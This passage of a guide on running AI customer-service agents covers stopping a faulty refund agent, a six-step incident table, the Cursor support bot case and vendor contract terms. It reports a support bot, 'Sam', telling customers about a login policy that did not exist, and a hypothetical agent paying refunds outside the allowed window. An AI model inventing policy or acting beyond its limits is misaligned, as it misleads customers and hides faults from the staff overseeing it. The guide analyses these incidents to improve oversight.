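The shift lead should therefore stop the tool at once and narrow the restriction once staff know more. If the fault affects only purchases outside the refund window, the agent can resume paying other refunds while staff handle late requests. Some faults, such as closing the wrong customer's account, justify a longer stop even if they are rare. The practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study feared agents that keep running with no clear owner to switch them off. They feared this more when a failing agent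 could change records, because the harm might be impossible to undo.

Managers should not criticise a shift lead who stops the agent in good faith, even if the stop turns out to be unnecessary. Otherwise, the next shift lead will wait for proof before stopping it.

### The order of work after a failure

The table gives six steps for handling an incident, with a leader for each under the shared arrangement.

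| Step | Who leads | In the headphones case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop or restrict the agent | Shift lead or engineer on call | Switch off the refund tool, then limit the restriction to late requests |
| 2. Preserve records | Engineer, with the vendor | Save the procedure, articles, tool settings, model version and traces, and suspend routine deletion |
| 3. Find affected customers | Analyst, with operations | List refunds paid outside the window and conversations that used "Returns by post" |
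| 4. Repair the harm | Head of customer service, with compliance and finance | Decide whether customers keep the money, and whether to honour promises of 30 days |
| 5. Find the cause | A reviewer who neither wrote nor approved the change | Replay the conversation with and without the old article, on both models |
| 6. Approve the restart | Agent lead, with compliance if a coded limit changes | Confirm that staff have corrected the article and the tool, and that the tests pass |

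Preserving records comes early because a well-meant correction can destroy evidence. If the knowledge manager overwrites the old article on a platform that keeps no earlier versions, nobody can replay the conversation as it happened. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% of 300 business leaders were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident. The survey was about security and was run by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against online fraud, so the figure is only a rough guide to customer service.

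The retailer should help customers before it knows the cause, because an investigation can take days. Some customers may have read a promise of 30 days for returns but still be within the real 14-day window. If the retailer messages them on the first day, they can return their purchases in time, and the retailer may avoid a claim like the one Air Canada lost.

To find the cause, an engineer can repeat the replay test described earlier on both the old and new models, each with and without the old article. If only the new model with the old article offers the refund, neither change alone caused the fault. The retailer should then correct the article and the tool, and add the case to the tests it runs after every model change. The engineer can run this experiment only if the vendor still offers the old model.

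Koch and Wellbrock make the IT or security owner accountable for responding to incidents. That suits an attack on the agent, but the agent lead is the better coordinator for a wrong refund, which mostly requires decisions about policy and customers. Because the lead approved the faulty release, the reviewer, not the lead, should investigate the cause and confirm that the repair addresses it before the agent restarts.

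### Cursor's invented login policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that customers who contacted support received an email from "Sam", an AI bot, saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist.

Anysphere confirmed the main facts in a Reddit post, which Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces. Michael Truell, a cofounder, wrote "We have no such policy" and blamed an incorrect response from a support bot. He added that the company had changed its session security and was checking whether this had caused the logouts. A race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which events occur, appears to have caused them on slow connections.

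The commercial damage is less certain. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations based on users' reports, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* also treats the cancellations as unconfirmed reports. Truell's posts did not mention them, and Anysphere did not reply to Goldman's questions.

The invented policy may also have hidden the bug. Each complaint about a logout could have helped the engineers find it, but customers had no reason to pursue a complaint if they believed Sam. A support bot that cannot find a policy in the company's documents should pass the question to a person, who might recognise a technical fault.

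Anysphere publicly corrected the false statement, refunded the developer who raised the problem, fixed the bug and began labelling AI replies to support emails. It kept using AI-assisted replies as the first filter for those emails. In his posts, Truell did not mention any search for other customers who had received the same false answer, which is the third step in the table. The label is useful, but it does not make later answers more accurate. At least the explanation came from a founder rather than a support employee.

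### What contracts with vendors usually cover

According to Elsayed and Jones, regulators argue that the company that deploys an agent should be responsible for it, not the vendor of its model. The retailer's contracts determine how much of a loss it can pass on. None of the works cited here has surveyed contracts for customer agents. The terms below are common in business software and AI services, but contracts differ, and large clients can often negotiate better terms.

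Vendors usually promise that the service will be available but not that its answers will be right. In their standard terms, they warn that AI output may contain errors and make the client responsible for checking it. They often exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and cap their total liability at the fees the client paid over the previous 12 months. If a vendor also agrees to cover legal claims against the client, it usually covers claims over matters such as copyright, not bad advice to customers.

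Suppose the retailer pays $50,000 a year and a fault in the vendor's software causes 1,000 wrong refunds of $80. The retailer loses $80,000, but with such a cap it could recover at most $50,000, and only if it proved that the vendor had broken the contract. In the headphones case, the vendor would blame the retailer's outdated article. Under pricing like Intercom's, the retailer might also owe the vendor $0.99 for the wrong refund.

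Clients can normally export their transcripts, but access to traces is less certain. A vendor may delete them after a few weeks or treat its own prompts and model settings as confidential. The retailer should ask for the right to export full traces, including the exact model version, and to suspend deletion during an incident. It should also agree with the vendor on how quickly the vendor's engineers must help. Without these terms, the second step of the incident process depends on the vendor's willingness to cooperate.

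Standard terms often let a vendor update its service without the client's consent as long as the update does not materially reduce what the service does. A vendor may regard a newer model as an improvement and give little or no warning. Google's May 2026 announcement came only three days before the change could take effect. If its tests take ten working days, the retailer needs at least that much notice and the right to keep the old model until the tests finish. A platform vendor can rarely promise more notice than it receives from the company that makes the model, so the retailer should also ask about the vendor's contract with that company.

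When a contract ends, the client often has about 30 days to export its data before the vendor deletes it. The European Union's Data Act gives customers of most cloud services a right to take their data to another provider, although vendors can withhold some data to protect trade secrets.

Articles and transcripts are easy to move to another vendor because they are text. Procedures are harder to move because one platform's building blocks and tool calls may not work on another. The retailer should also take the change history, the approvals, the test cases and the conversations its staff have labelled. It will need the test cases and labelled conversations to check the next vendor's agent, and the change history to answer complaints about the old one. A trial export before signing would show which of these the vendor can supply.
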